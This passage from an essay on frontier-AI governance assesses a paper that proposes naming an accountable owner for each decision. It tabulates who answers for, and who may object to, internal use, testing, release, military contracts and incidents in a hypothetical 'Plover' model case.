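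The paper is better at explaining how these ideas might work than at showing that they do. Its fifty historical examples are illustrations, as it acknowledges, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they disclose. It also admits that some complex failures won't trace back to one person. Still, naming an owner is cheap, and in the Plover case it would have filled most of the gaps. One way to do it, using the arrangements above, would be:

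| Decision | Who answers for it | Who can object | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Calder's chief executive | The regulator, which can order limits; Calder's staff | Work continues, up to a fixed number of copies |
| Classified testing | Head of the civilian regulator, with the NSA's testers and evidence | Calder, before a cleared appeals board | Only approved defenders get access |
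| Public release | Head of the civilian regulator | Calder; the NSA, which can ask for more time | Calder may sell access but not publish the weights |
| Military contract | Defence secretary | Congress; the regulator, if it finds a fault | The Pentagon waits, or the secretary signs a waiver |
| Serious incident | Head of the civilian regulator | Calder, within 48 hours | An emergency stop lapses after 14 days |

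In this version, the regulator has the NSA's evidence, the power to hold back a release and a short emergency stop, all of which it lacked in the example. That makes it a more tempting target for lobbyists and presidents, so the appeals board, the NSA and Congress need to know what it is doing and have powers that it can't take away. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a central coordinator for warnings about frontier AI, with an oversight board, limits on how it may use companies' reports, and powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

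Criminals might still have attacked the hospitals in October, because no AI regulator can make a hospital install a repair. But the regulator could have stopped Plover that Friday night, and its head would have had to explain on Monday why the model was on sale.
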